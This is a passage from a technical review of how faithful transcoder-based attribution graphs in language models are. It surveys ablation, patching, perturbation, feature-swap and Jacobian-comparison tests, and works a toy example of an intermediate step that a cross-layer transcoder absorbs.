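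*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) also supports the finding that activation is a poor guide to a feature's effect. Switching off the most active transcoder features often left the output unchanged, and on some prompts this was true even with nearly all of them off. The paper attributes this at least partly to relevant information in the reconstruction error. If so, tests that only switch off features will miss some of what drives the output.

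### Effects on other features

Ameisen and colleagues again switched off every feature in each graph for the feature-to-feature test, and recorded how the activations of later features changed. They divided each change by the later feature's original activation and took the absolute value. They compared these values with the influence scores using a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank their items in the same order and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts.

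In the plotted examples, few pairs of features had a high influence score but no measured effect, or a low score but a large effect. The score is therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect each other. But it combines the direct edge with all longer paths, so the correlation doesn't show how accurate the direct edges are on their own.

Some of the agreement also comes from the patching method itself. The researchers patched three layers, from the layer $i$ where the source feature reads to layer $i+2$. If the target reads at layer $i+1$, $i+2$ or $i+3$, constrained patching almost guarantees the effect of the direct edge. In a 17-layer CLT, 45 of the 136 possible pairs of layers are this close together. The share of feature pairs could be higher or lower, because features aren't spread evenly over layers.

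For these nearby pairs, the patching range could raise or lower the correlation. If the direct edge accounts for most of the influence score, the score and the measured effect are bound to agree fairly well. If much of the score comes from longer paths, which the clamping blocks, the measured effect may be too small even if the graph is right. For targets further away, later MLPs can respond, so the graph could be wrong about them. Separate correlations for near and distant pairs would show how much of the 0.72 comes from each.

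### Disturbing both models in the same way

The most general test compares the inner states of the local replacement model and the underlying model after a disturbance at a single token position, with attention patterns frozen in both. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the models by adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random vector, or changing an upstream feature. They consider changing an upstream feature the most realistic of the three. A random vector may point in directions that the model hardly uses, and encoder vectors are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.

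At each later layer, they subtracted each model's normal activations from its disturbed ones and compared the two resulting change vectors in direction and size. One layer after the disturbance, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4.

These two numbers are consistent with each other. If two vectors have the same length and the squared error is divided by that length squared, then

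$$\text{error} = 2\,(1 - \text{cosine similarity}) = 2\,(1 - 0.8) = 0.4$$

One layer later, the local replacement model seems to predict the size of the change about right, but the direction it predicts is off by about 37 degrees. Some of this agreement may be automatic, since a vector added to the residual stream stays there in both models.

The mismatch grows with depth. Errors in direction grow gradually, but errors in size can become what the paper calls "catastrophically" large. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the reason. In the underlying model, a disturbance that lengthens the residual stream vector also raises the denominator, which shrinks the input to the next component. With a frozen denominator, this shrinking doesn't happen, so the local replacement model may respond too strongly, and later layers can amplify the excess.

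Larger dictionaries reduced reconstruction error, but the largest CLTs showed signs of slightly worse agreement in direction between predicted and measured effects, and their errors in the size of those effects grew more with depth. A CLT that reconstructs MLP outputs better is therefore not necessarily better at predicting how the model responds to a change.

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) predicted the direction of the effects about as well as cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the intervention, but the errors of the largest PLTs built up slightly faster over several layers. The researchers suggest that CLTs may benefit from shorter paths, which give errors fewer chances to compound.

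Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem to conflict with the case studies, where most interventions worked as expected. They conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level, but that predictions many layers ahead are much worse than predictions a few layers ahead. This matters particularly for long edges, because when a layer-3 feature writes to layer 13, the CLT is predicting how an MLP ten layers later will behave.

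### Swapping groups of features in Gemma 2

Researchers outside Anthropic have since tested CLTs on open models, often using scores computed from the graph, such as the replacement score, rather than intervening on the model. Such scores can move in a different direction from the model's behaviour. In their review of circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues describe training a set of GPT-2 PLTs with skip connections further, to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The researchers did not pursue the method.

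In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) intervened on the underlying model. They used a public CLT with about 2.5 million features for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Their program groups the features in a graph by how they respond to a few related prompts. For the Dallas prompt, it sorted 458 features into eight supernodes, such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)".

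The groups were tested by suppressing the features for one entity, amplifying those for another, and checking whether the model's answer changed to match. For example, swapping Dallas for a city in another state should produce that state's capital. One control used random features, with the same number in each layer as the labelled groups. A second control used the features with the highest influence scores, regardless of what they represent, and included enough of them to match the labelled groups' total influence.

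| Type of question | Pairs tested | Labelled groups | Random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

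Each percentage is the share of swaps after which the model's continuation contained the start of the intended answer. The labelled groups did much better than either control, so strong steering alone can't explain the results. The poor results for influence-matched features also show a limit of the influence score. Features for "capital" can be very influential on these prompts, but they are probably active whichever state the prompt is about, so changing them doesn't favour any particular answer.

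The swaps are weaker evidence about edges. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried changing the features for the city, state and capital in every combination, searched for a suitable steering strength, and counted the best result. Changing the features for the capital may produce the right answer without using the path from city to state. They also added decoder vectors to the residual stream at later layers, which can count an effect twice. On the other hand, they did not freeze attention, so the model could also respond through changes in attention.

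Automatic and human labels gave similar results in a smaller comparison. With Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, the automatic groups produced "Austin" for 40 states. Groups that used a person's labels for the target features produced it for 38, and random features produced it for none. The human-labelled graph has only 21 features in its groups, so a small set of well-chosen features worked almost as well as a much larger one.

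### Testing edge weights in long conversations

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) comes closer to testing individual edges, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It compares three kinds of SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, including one in which each feature describes a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. Its attribution graphs link features at layers 6, 11, 16 and 21.

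Der and colleagues took the 40 highest-weight edges between layers from each graph. For each edge, they added a unit vector in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured how the target's preactivation changed. They did this for 300 conversations and three kinds of SAE, a total of 36,000 interventions. The change had the predicted sign for nearly 100% of edges on average, and for at least 95% in every graph. Edge weights also correlated substantially with the size of the change, but less so in longer conversations. Der and colleagues think this is because longer texts produce more nonlinear effects, which a linear estimate leaves out.

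The correlation would not be perfect even in a fully linear model, because an edge weight includes the source's activation, whereas the experiment added a vector of the same length for every source. Doubling a source's activation doubles its edge weight but doesn't change the effect of the added vector.

Constrained patching often guarantees the predicted result, but this experiment doesn't, because it leaves the layers between source and target unclamped. However, the MLPs in those layers can contribute to the result, so the test measures a total effect. It also covers only the strongest edges, whose signs are the easiest to predict, and CLT edges may behave differently.

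### An image model

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied PLTs to FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. They used attribution graphs to choose features, changed those features, and had annotators compare the images made with and without the change, not telling them which was which. In one experiment, the researchers tried to override the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they were active together with the target.

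When Mazur and colleagues changed a feature, only the MLP containing it ran through a transcoder. Everything after that MLP ran as usual, so the results could contradict the graph. But each graph explains a single feature in the first 16 blocks of the model, while the annotators judged the final image, which depends on another 41 blocks. The experiment therefore shows that graphs can help researchers pick features to change, but doesn't establish whether particular edges are right.

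### Comparing Jacobians

Researchers can also compare a transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP it replaces, without intervening on any features. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* proposed reducing the difference between the two during training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures how well they match in finished transcoders, using the cosine similarity between the two matrices:

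$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{ij} (J_{\text{MLP}})_{ij}\,(J_{\text{transcoder}})_{ij}}{\left\| J_{\text{MLP}} \right\|_F \left\| J_{\text{transcoder}} \right\|_F}$$

$\| J \|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$. In the earlier example of the memorized list, the MLP's Jacobian had ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's had ones everywhere. Their alignment is $3 / (\sqrt{3} \times 3) \approx 0.58$, even though the transcoder's mechanism was wrong.

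For a Gemma Scope transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was only about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from what the paper calls neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors closely match a single MLP neuron. These features alone also scored about 0.3, and the remaining features scored about 0.05.

A good transcoder can still score low, because it should leave out the side effects of superposition. Sparsity also limits the score, because any small set of features or neurons leaves out part of the MLP. The gap between 0.3 and 0.05 is harder to explain in these ways, because both numbers come from the same transcoder.

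Two further results suggest that neuron features are the more reliable part of a transcoder. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features involved in addition lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features writing to the same subspace had strong effects. When a transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 was retrained from a different random start, only about 22,000 of its roughly one million features had a close match in the second run, and nearly half of these were neuron features. A graph built from the second transcoder could therefore have different nodes and edges for the same language model.

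These measurements concern PLTs. The researchers also ran a preliminary test on two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature used its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that cross-layer connections may be unfaithful to the model. But a feature that correctly represents a computation shared by several layers would not resemble a single neuron either. The test didn't measure the CLTs' Jacobians or intervene on the model, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

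### Which tests would detect a missing step

The A–B–C chain shows which of these methods could detect an intermediate step that a CLT has absorbed. As before, C takes input only from B = ReLU(A − 1), and the CLT replaces B with a skip-layer write of two thirds of A.

| Change | Effect on C's input in the underlying model | Effect predicted by the CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the A feature off, lowering A from 3 to 0 | −2 | −2 |
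| Strengthen the A feature, raising A from 3 to 4 | +1 | +0.67 |
| Add 1 in A's direction after layer 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Remove A from the input to the layer-2 MLP only | −2 | 0 |

Switching features off can't detect whether the CLT has absorbed intermediate steps, because the CLT still predicts the right result when it has. Both ablation studies with 20 prompts could therefore give high correlations even if the CLT had absorbed many steps. Swapping groups of features has a similar weakness. If the CLT has no feature for intermediate step B, there is no B group to swap, and swapping A can still change the output as expected.

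The edge test with SAEs would probably also miss the step if researchers applied it to a CLT. Adding a vector in A's direction raises C's input by 1, but the edge weight predicts an increase of 0.67 because it includes the skip-layer write. The predicted sign is correct, and an error of a third would have little effect on a correlation over many edges.

Perturbing both models can reveal the step only if the perturbation comes after layer 1. The layer-2 MLP then responds to the new value of A, but the CLT has already computed its A feature and has nothing at layer 2 that reads A. The residual stream changes by 1 in both A's and B's directions in the underlying model, but only in A's direction in the local replacement model. The cosine similarity is about 0.71 and the normalized squared error is 0.5. Increasing the A feature itself by 1 instead gives values of about 0.98 and 0.06, which look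 like good agreement.

A similarity of 0.71 would not stand out in practice, because Ameisen and colleagues found values of about 0.6 to 0.8 for their largest CLT one layer after a disturbance. The result would also be the same if B were in an error node instead of a skip-layer write, since errors stay constant. An average score can therefore show that the models respond differently, but not that absorbed steps are the reason. PLTs have lower squared error one layer after an intervention, as expected if CLTs skip steps, but other differences between the dictionaries could also explain this.

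Comparing Jacobians at layer 2 would detect the missing step too, but it would also flag skip-layer writes that correctly merge duplicate features.

The most direct test of the step is to remove A from the layer-2 MLP's input, but this is hard to do cleanly in a language model because feature directions overlap. A coarser test is to remove only the A feature's write to layer 1 and run the underlying model twice, once with all later MLP outputs clamped to their original values and once with them free to change. In the chain, C's input stays at 2 in the clamped run and falls to 0 in the free run, so A's entire effect on C passes through the layer-2 MLP, even though the graph shows a direct edge.

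In a larger model, the difference between the two runs would also include effects that pass through features shown in the graph. Researchers would have to subtract these effects and rule out that the later MLPs only amplify A.
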